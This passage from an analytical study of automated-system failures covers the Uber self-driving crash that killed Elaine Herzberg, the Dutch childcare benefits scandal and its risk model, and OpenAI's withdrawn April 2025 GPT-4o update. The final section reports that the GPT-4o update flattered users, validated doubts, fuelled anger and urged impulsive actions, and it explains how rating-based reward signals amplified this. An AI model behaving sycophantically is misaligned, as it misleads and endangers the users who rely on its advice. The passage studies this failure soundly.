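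It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software also stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the class changed, so each new label turned her into a new object with no past. The car's log and the cabin video together give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
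| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; class "vehicle", not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; class "other", stationary | |
| 4.2 | Class "vehicle", stationary | |
| 3.9 | Class "vehicle", moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class alternates several times between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Class "bicycle", stationary | |
| 2.5 | Class "bicycle", moving along the next lane | |
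| 1.5 | Class "other", stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Class "bicycle", fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; braking suppressed | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; gentle slowdown planned | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The car's sensors worked, and the car tracked Herzberg for about four seconds before the software placed her even partly in its lane. Plotting her positions over that time would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software discarded them.

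The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, which triggered two of Uber's rules. The first applied to emergencies, defined as situations that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software waited one second before braking so that it could check whether the hazard was real and the operator could have a chance to take over. Uber called this "action suppression", and no alarm sounded while it lasted. Under the second rule, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, instead of braking hard to make the crash less severe. When the alarm sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

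The one-second delay looks like the decisive fault, but a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the limit on how fast braking could build up was at least as important. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. If the software had started to brake at once, it could have reduced the car's speed by

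½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph.

The car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash Uber removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With those changes, a similar calculation gives an impact speed of roughly 25 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a press report of a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car, which takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace. With that extra half-second, the event would have been a near miss, and probably very few people would have heard of it.

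### The operator's attention

While the car was still parked in Uber's garage, the operator put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, out of the cabin camera's view. Streaming service records show that a television programme played on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., starting a few minutes before the car reached a public road.

NTSB staff found that the operator looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes out of 31.5. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, seven times for three seconds or more. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at the speed limit covers a third of a mile. It came on her first lap of the route, on the same stretch of road where Herzberg died 23 minutes later.

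That long glance was a precursor event, because everything that led to the crash, except the pedestrian, was already present. The camera recorded the glance, but nobody was watching the footage. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Such a system could have alerted the operator and a supervisor 23 minutes before the crash.

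An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. In a test four days later, a police officer in the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. The car came out of a bend only 3.9 seconds before impact, and drivers on a bend tend not to look beyond their own lane. Even after allowing for this, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react, compared with about one second for the actual operator.

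The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which fits the evidence only partly. She had driven the same loop 73 times with the system in control, and people tend to stop watching after that kind of experience. But the gaze measurements cover a single trip, so they can't show whether her attention had declined since she started the job. Vigilance research also explains why attention drifts after half an hour of looking at an empty road more easily than why someone would start a television programme before leaving the garage. She did that deliberately, though complacency may have led her to believe it was safe.

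### From two operators to one

Two people used to ride in each Uber test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat beside them with a laptop and noted anything odd the car did. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the note-taking, and that using one person per car allowed it to run more test cars.

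Uber probably wanted more cars so that it could log more miles. Macrae cites press reports that operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible. Developers of self-driving cars want miles because they produce data and because investors and rivals count them. With one operator per car instead of two, the same staff can put up to twice as many cars on the road. Uber had 40 cars and 254 operators in Tempe when Herzberg died.

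When Uber cut its test crews from two operators to one, it left only one person to watch the road. It also gave the remaining operator a reason to look away, because she now had to use the tablet, and nobody else in the car could see what she was doing. Uber's managers said that they seldom looked at video from the cabin, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. The colleague in the next seat was best placed to report one, so Uber probably also lost many of the reports that prompted its video checks. Nobody ever reported the operator in Tempe, who had switched to working alone in late October. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of the year.

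Uber had some warning that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators doing so, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It made so few checks that it must have missed others. Uber treated each case as individual misconduct, which Reason called the person approach, and apparently did not ask why so many people were breaking a rule that could cost them their jobs. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" would have suggested an answer, that people cannot stay attentive for long when little happens. Uber let operators drive for up to four and a half hours without a break. Pressure to drive more miles had also led it to put only one operator in each car, so nobody was there to notice if an operator driving a familiar loop at night stopped watching the road.

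### Braking, false alarms and comfort

Other decisions had weakened the car's ability to brake. Uber did not let the software make emergency stops. *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Urbanism Next's summary of the NTSB's first findings, gives the company's reason as reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". In the final report, Uber explained more specifically that the software was still in development and sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and that the company did not want it to make violent manoeuvres in response.

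This was partly a safety argument, and a fair one. A car that stops dead for no reason at 45 mph may cause a crash behind it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. (It is unclear how many of those followed a needless stop.)

Journalists reported passenger comfort as a second motive for restricting braking. Julie Bort of Business Insider wrote that Uber's product team had asked engineers to limit passengers to one "bad experience" per ride, and that a decision to restrict sudden braking and swerving soon followed. Daisuke Wakabayashi of the New York Times reported that staff were preparing for a visit by the company's new chief executive and wanted to give him a smooth ride. Macrae also treats the suppression of braking partly as an attempt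 to smooth the car's motion. The NTSB did not investigate the comfort target, so the evidence for this link comes from press reports. The two motives are compatible, because passengers feel a jolt when the car reacts to a false alarm. But Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so on most trips there was only the operator's comfort to protect.

A short chain of decisions links ride comfort to the crash. The software's false alarms made the ride rough. Engineers could have reduced them by improving object recognition, but it was quicker to make the software wait before reacting. The wait was safe only if someone else braked for real hazards, so the design gave that job to the operator. The software did not alert her when it had detected something and was waiting, presumably because a warning for each false alarm would also have been a nuisance.

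The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system would also have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's alarm.

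These results come from Volvo, which assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Its pedestrian system was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed that night. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash on a track with a standard XC90 and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal. Uber solved the interference problem within nine months of Herzberg's death by changing the frequency of its own radars.

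Uber's engineers weakened the braking because they expected an operator to step in. Its managers removed one of the two operators because they thought a tablet made the job manageable for one person. The NTSB considered the loss of the second operator even more serious because Uber had also removed or weakened technical safeguards. Uber had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety management.

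### Warnings inside the company and rules outside it

Uber's training department knew about the hazard that killed Herzberg. In their second week of training, operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which stepped out where there was no crosswalk. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road, and the fleet had driven this loop about 50,000 times. Yet the software had no way to assume that a person in the road away from a crosswalk might be crossing it. As with the Challenger seals, one part of the organisation knew about the problem, but that knowledge had not changed what another part built.

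The city had also created a hazard. On the wide strip between the two carriageways, decorative brickwork looked like a footpath and led to a point where nobody was supposed to cross. Signs directed people to the crosswalk, 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

The most explicit warning came from Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving operation, who emailed senior colleagues five days before the crash, according to a December 2018 report by Amir Efrati in The Information. Miller complained that the cars were often in accidents, that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some operators seemed poorly trained. He added that incidents that could have ended badly went uninvestigated for days. Macrae, citing this article among others, says more cautiously that Uber reportedly did not always act quickly on safety incidents and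 concerns.

Miller's figures seem hard to reconcile with the NTSB's count of 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months, but both may be right. The NTSB counted only cars in autonomous mode, and test cars can be damaged in many other ways. The email also doesn't prove that the company ignored him. Five days is a short time to reorganise a test programme, and hindsight bias makes his email stand out from everything else senior staff were reading that week. The unreviewed incidents are stronger evidence, because they suggest that Uber had no reliable way to learn from near misses even when employees reported them. Operators also had no authority to stop testing if they were worried. After the crash, Uber let any employee report a safety concern and request a halt to testing.

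Accounts of the mood at Uber before the crash conflict. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that Uber dropped the second operator "since everything was going so well", and he accused the company itself of automation complacency. Wakabayashi, however, reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions. Landsberg's account suggests that success had lulled the company, whereas Wakabayashi's suggests it was taking risks to catch up. The system disengaged once on the night of the crash, about 19 minutes before impact, and the operator took control within three seconds, so she did respond promptly when an alarm sounded in good time.

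Arizona required very little of Uber. A 2015 order from the governor allowed companies to test self-driving cars without applying to anyone. A second order, signed less than three weeks before the crash, required a written statement only from companies whose cars had no person inside. Uber's cars always had someone inside, so it never submitted one. According to press reports that Macrae cites, Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked its licences for breaking the rules there. Federal regulators asked developers for voluntary safety reports but did not evaluate them. By late 2019 they had received 16, while 62 companies held permits to test in California.

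Stricter rules might not have saved Herzberg. California reviewed applications and required operators to have special training, but it also allowed a single operator. Pennsylvania's guidance, which officials wrote after the crash and partly because of it, would have come closer to saving her. It requires companies that test above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single one enhanced training.

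### Macrae's five domains

Macrae tried to develop a general account of how autonomous systems fail from this case. He collected 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He analysed them by constant comparative coding, a method social scientists use to build a theory from texts. He labelled every passage that described a relevant aspect of the crash, then compared the labels across documents and merged them into fewer concepts, revising them until they accounted for all the patterns of failure. Finally, he compared the result with existing theories, including those of Perrow, Turner and Vaughan, and grouped the concepts into five domains of risk. He named the framework SOTEC, after the domains' initials.

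Structural risks come from how parts of a system depend on each other. In Tempe, the software could not make a correct prediction because it had failed to classify Herzberg, and without that prediction it did not brake early. Organisational risks come from how people arrange, supervise and regulate the work, and include the cut to one operator and Arizona's lack of oversight. Technological risks come from what the machine can and cannot do. Uber's software, for example, tended to drop an object's history. Epistemic risks come from how people, or the system itself, produce knowledge and ignorance. Jaywalkers may be an example, since Uber's trainers knew about them but its software did not allow for them. Cultural risks come from shared values, norms and practices, and could include Uber's casual attitude to its own rules. Its policy was to test operators for drugs before hiring and after crashes,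 for example, but it never tested this operator, even after Herzberg's death.

The domains overlap considerably, so an investigator can't use the framework to count causes or work out what share of an accident was organisational. Action suppression, for example, appears in three domains: as a structural feature that let a small problem grow, as an organisational failure to keep the operator informed, and as a technological choice to smooth the car's motion. The framework is more useful as a checklist. An investigator who has found a technical fault can go through the other four domains and ask what allowed a car with that fault onto a public road. With action suppression, the investigator would move from the code to the comfort target, and then to the assumption that an operator would always be watching.

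Macrae rightly describes the framework as provisional. It is based on a single crash, and nearly half of the documents were press reports, many based on unnamed sources. The parts about Uber's culture and internal pressures depend most on these reports. Macrae also worked backwards from an accident. Other companies testing cars in 2018 may have had similar gaps in supervision and similar pressure to log miles, yet killed no one. Without comparing Uber with such companies, nobody can tell which of the patterns make a crash more likely.

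Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, applied the framework to healthcare, interviewing 40 people who develop, manage or regulate AI in that field. This time he used template analysis, which starts from existing categories and adjusts them to fit new material. He kept the five domains and added patterns of resilience, meaning ways in which people and organisations may counter each kind of risk. This is some evidence that the domains apply beyond Uber, but it is limited because an analyst who begins with five categories will probably find things to put in them. Interviews also record what people believe about risk, which may differ from what causes or prevents harm.

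### Who was to blame

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of an accident. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. After these it listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the actions of Herzberg, who had crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

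The agency says that it does not assign blame, and prosecutors considered criminal charges separately. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that, under the plea agreement, her conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

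There is a strong case for holding Vasquez responsible. Her job was to watch the road, and nothing obstructed her view. Uber had trained her to expect jaywalkers and had told her not to use a phone. She looked away from the road for a third of the journey. She then told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, which the records contradict. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the programme and was reading work messages on another phone. This can't be settled from the gaze data, because the camera did not show what she was looking at. Other operators had met jaywalkers in the same cars, with the same software, without killing any of them. It is also reasonable to expect a person who is asked to be the last safeguard not to give up the job in secret.

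Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, worried that such cases would spread. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the person nearest to a complex automated system can likewise absorb the legal and moral blame, by accident or by design, and so protect the system and those who built it. She defined a moral crumple zone as a case in which people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had only limited control over an automated system's behaviour. Her first full example is Three Mile Island, where newspapers blamed "human error" within two weeks.

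Vasquez fits the definition less well than the reactor operators, who were trying to do their job with bad instruments. She had a clear view and a brake pedal, and according to the NTSB's analysis, she could have stopped the car in time if she had been looking. The only limit on her control was the difficulty of sustained monitoring, which she does not seem to have attempted.

Elish's idea better describes how everyone else was treated. Uber's managers had removed the second operator, left the cabin video largely unwatched and accepted software that depended on constant human attention, although decades of research had shown that people are bad at sustaining it. Both Vasquez and the managers can be blamed, but only she faced charges.

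Examining Uber's decisions was also more useful for preventing another crash, because they affected all 40 cars in Tempe every night, while Vasquez was driving only one. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had put a second operator back in each car, left Volvo's braking switched on and limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that Arizona had changed none of its requirements, and that other companies could still test there as Uber had on the night Herzberg died.

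## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: warnings without a single accident

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefit, often for whole years at a time, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The harm built up through many separate letters to parents, so there was no single accident for a warning to precede, as there was when the Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg.

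This makes the idea of a precursor event harder to apply. A wrongful demand for €20,000 is already an accident for the family that receives it, and it is also a precursor to the next wrongful demand, because the same rules and working methods will produce it. Nuclear analysts could ask how close Davis-Besse came to core damage because core damage is a definite end point. Nobody could sensibly ask in 2014 how close the tax authority was to a scandal, since it was already harming people. But an official reading a complaint could still have asked whether the same thing was likely to happen to other families.

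### A rule that made small errors expensive

The tax authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, pays childcare benefit in advance and later works out what each family was due. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents on low incomes could get back up to 96% of their childcare costs and had to pay the rest. Officials took the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing.

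Suppose, with invented numbers, that childcare cost €12,000 in a year and the state paid €10,800 of it. A mother can prove that she paid €1,100 of her €1,200 share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she must repay the full €10,800 because of a €100 gap. If officials had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have owed €90.

A missing signature could have the same effect. Parents on low incomes received the most benefit, so they had the most to repay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they also recorded, without checking, that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The parent then could not repay in instalments.

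### How the model chose whom to check

About 583,000 households received the benefit, far more than officials could check by hand. From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen used a "risk classification model" to choose which new applications and changes to existing ones officials should review. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible, explained the model in a finance ministry letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

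Staff chose possible indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. They trained the model on thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave more weight to indicators that separated the two groups well. Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every draft decision a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as staffing allowed.

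*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), the Dutch data protection authority's investigation of the model, reported that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The number must often have been higher, because the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) counted about 79,000 people whom officials had reviewed after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019, or roughly 1,100 a month for childcare and rent benefit together.

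The training data labelled an application "incorrect" if an official had found something wrong with it under very strict rules, so the model probably learned to pick out people who struggled with paperwork as readily as people who cheated. Toeslagen also trained the model on cases it had previously selected, which can entrench a bias because officials find errors where they look for them. Toeslagen did review some randomly chosen applications, which would have corrected part of the problem.

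One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Van Huffelen gave two reasons for including it. A criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and had claimed benefits in their names, and staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score, but never enough on its own for the model to select someone. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch. Several accounts get this wrong, including *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which describes an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Toeslagen did unlawfully keep records of second nationalities, but the data protection authority established that the model did not use them.

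In October 2018, staff removed the nationality indicator for childcare benefit because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors. The model also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which indicated how long the person had been in the Netherlands. The ministry acknowledged the link between the number's age and nationality only in 2022.

The officials who reviewed the selected applications knew neither the score nor the reason for it. Hiding the score had some merit, since a reviewer who sees a high score may go looking for fraud. But without the score or the reason, reviewers could not tell parents what had prompted the check, or notice that the model was selecting people for bad reasons. They lacked this information largely because of how Toeslagen organised the work, and would have known just as little if the model had been a short list of written rules.

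Reviewers asked parents for documents and judged their applications against the law. According to Toeslagen's own later count of childcare applications, reviewers stopped the benefit in about 9,100 cases, reduced it in 5,800, left it unchanged in 6,700 and raised it in 1,800. They stopped the benefit without first sending a reminder in about 6,700 of the 9,100 cases.

### Who received the warnings

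In 2013, the model's first year, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After Toeslagen explained it, the deputy accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but said they could be in practice. Toeslagen could have tested this by comparing the people the model selected with everyone else. It evaluated the model over the years, but mainly its technical performance, the handling of cases and the money it brought in. Staff did not properly examine whom the model was selecting until late 2019.

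Parents complained to Toeslagen first. In 2014 its anti-fraud team, which looked for childcare businesses that organised fraud, investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and Toeslagen stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it. Parents who asked which documents were missing often got no answer. Toeslagen treated each objection as a separate dispute with someone it already suspected, so receiving many similar complaints did not lead it to doubt its methods.

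The courts mostly supported Toeslagen. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, so officials could reasonably conclude that they were applying the law correctly. On 8 March 2017, however, the Council ruled in favour of one of the Eindhoven parents. Five days later Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at Toeslagen, wrote in an internal memo that the department had acted wrongly towards the whole group and should compensate them.

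Palmen's superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in the autumn of 2020. Her managers had years to act on it, whereas Robbie Miller sent his email at Uber five days before the crash. The memo was also much harder to dismiss as another anxious message from a colleague, because the country's highest administrative court had just agreed with her about one of the families. To follow her advice, her managers would have had to admit that the department had wronged all the other families too.

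The data protection authority received tips in April and July 2017 that Toeslagen was recording second nationalities, and the April informant suspected that Toeslagen checked foreign applicants more often. When the regulator asked about this, the tax authority replied that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen conceded that this reply had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. By then 21 months had passed and the childcare model no longer used the nationality indicator.

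In August 2017 the national ombudsman published a report on 232 of the Eindhoven families. It criticised Toeslagen's treatment of them as disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The tax authority and the responsible state secretary received the report, but neither had to follow its recommendation. Because it dealt with a single investigation, they could treat the affair as an isolated mistake. The families waited until the end of 2019 for compensation.

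Four public bodies, including the ombudsman and the national audit office, had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The government received these warnings as general advice, and no official had to account for what happened to a particular family.

The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to wide public attention from September 2018, and members of parliament began to press ministers for answers. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. Toeslagen stopped running the model the following month, but only because it needed the reviewers for a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

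Barry Turner's theory fits these years better than the engineers' definitions of a precursor. The warnings conflicted with Toeslagen's official beliefs that parents without the right papers were probably cheating and that its own methods were lawful. The incubation period ended when journalists and politicians put together cases that Toeslagen had dealt with one at a time.

### The scale of the harm and the official findings

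Early estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000. About 69,000 people had applied for redress by the time applications closed at the end of 2023. The government had recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims by March 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

The true number may be much lower. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people closely involved in the assessments said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If they are right, about 23,000 remain, which is close to the early estimate. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* reports that a court found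 that a family who had received about €690,000 had not been victims of bias. The government had assumed that Toeslagen stopped the mother's benefit without warning, but its records showed repeated letters asking for evidence.

In July 2020 the data protection authority found that Toeslagen had broken the law in three ways: by keeping the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, by using nationality in the model, and by using nationality to look for organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

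A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and held ministers, parliament, the administrative courts and the tax authority responsible. A broader parliamentary inquiry into Dutch anti-fraud policy published its report, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), in February 2024. The report traced much of the misery to bad choices politicians and officials had made in designing, introducing and applying the laws. It also concluded that the state had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters, and warned that it could happen again.

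### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International focused its criticism on the model, arguing that using nationality to assess risk was racial profiling, and that a self-learning system which its own users could not inspect left parents unable to defend themselves. Its report described the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), less carefully presented the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents as a result of profiling in the algorithm.

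Others attribute the scandal mainly to the law and the people who upheld it. The journalist Jesse Frederik argued in 2020 that the scandal had tens of thousands of victims but no villains. After the Bulgarian fraud, politicians of nearly every party wanted tougher checks, and Toeslagen had to recover enough money to pay for its own anti-fraud work. The Council of State could have softened the all-or-nothing rule much earlier, and later admitted it had waited too long.

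The evidence mostly favours this second account. Toeslagen was reclaiming whole years of benefit well before it had the model. The model only selected applications for review while the benefit was still provisional, and was not used in the checks after the end of each year. Toeslagen found that about 6,900 childcare reviews prompted by the model involved parents whom the government had recognised as victims. That is at most about one in six of the 43,000 parents recognised by 2026, although Toeslagen made the count before the government had finished assessing everyone.

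Under the supervision of two professors, Toeslagen also compared a sample of these files with files that officials had checked for other reasons. Families in the two groups had similar outcomes, and where there were differences, the families selected by the model had often done slightly better. Scrapping the model but keeping the law would probably have harmed other families in the same way. Most of the selected parents would have faced a delay and a modest correction if Toeslagen had kept the model but applied the law proportionately.

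The model affected which families officials checked. Single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those it selected. The ministry attributed this partly to low earners receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias. This unequal selection is a serious wrong even if the model caused only a minority of the harm. Such a wrong can also occur without machine learning. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how a simple set of rules, which another Dutch agency used to check student grants from 2012 to 2023, also contributed to indirect discrimination.

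Nobody can calculate the model's share exactly. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the anti-fraud team's investigations had not used the model. Four months later it admitted that another team had added the risk scores to its assessments of suspected abuse and could pass them on to the anti-fraud investigators. The figure of one in six therefore leaves out any family that investigators pursued partly because of a score. Toeslagen also had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, and an employee had deleted the results of most of its searches by nationality.

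### Compensation and reform

Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, has been the state secretary in charge of redress since December 2024, apart from a short break in 2025. By February 2026 the government had assessed all the recognised parents, who receive at least €30,000 each and on average more than €40,000. About 19,000 had also claimed for further losses, such as a home or job, but only 3,300 had received a settlement by March. About 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to switch to one of two faster procedures.

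Four in five victims choose the slower compensation route, which a foundation runs. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that in September 2026 the foundation was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to handle at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that in October the cabinet sent parliament a bill that sets out the steps and deadlines more clearly.

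Reform of the system itself has been slower. In 2023 Toeslagen adopted safeguards for any future selection tool, including checks that the data suit the purpose and that the law allows their use. The government also planned to replace the benefit with direct payments to childcare providers, which would spare parents the risk of large repayments, but by 2025 it had postponed the start to 2029. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

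Staff also warned during the redress operation that the ministry was recognising large numbers of people as victims who were not, according to internal emails and memos obtained by NRC. Senior officials and ministers disregarded the warnings, and the parents who had been wronged waited longer for help. The ministry says it will not reclaim compensation paid to people who were not victims.

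## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the AI model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Over the weekend users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering, and on Monday 28 April the company started to withdraw the update. OpenAI took about three days to act, whereas the Dutch tax authority took years to act on complaints from parents. But some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was wrong, and the company had gone ahead because its measurements looked good.

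Researchers call this fault sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI admitted in its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

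### How user ratings weakened the check on flattery

OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned to predict text, then trains it on examples of good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Each rating combines several scores, called reward signals, which may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the weights shape how the finished model behaves.

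Some reward signals come from human judgements. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes the usual method, in which crowd-workers choose the response they prefer and developers train a second model to predict those choices. ChatGPT users also judge responses, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on these clicks.

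A thumbs-down is useful information because it usually means that something went wrong. But users can click before they have acted on a reply's advice, so a click mostly records whether the reply pleased them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people give higher ratings to responses that affirm them, and that models trained on people's preferences also favour such responses. OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

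The company thinks that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan. The primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is the weighted average of the two signals:

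| Weight on user ratings | Reward for frank reply | Reward for flattering reply | Effect of training on the odds of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Divides them by about 150 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Divides them by about 7 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Multiplies them by nearly 3 |

The last column follows from the usual training objective, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes as maximising reward while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed starting point. If training fully achieves this objective, then

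odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^((R_flattering − R_frank)/β)

Here R is the total reward for each reply, and β (0.04 in this example) sets how strictly training keeps the model near its starting point. A small difference in reward can therefore cause a large difference in behaviour.

In the middle row, the primary signal still outweighs the new one. A developer who tested that version would see mostly frank replies and might conclude that the new signal was harmless, although most of the protection against flattery has gone. A second change with a similar effect would then make flattery the more likely reply. OpenAI reported something like this. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic. Besides the new signal, the changes included fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains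 from a user's earlier conversations). Perrow's theory of accidents would predict this sort of interaction.

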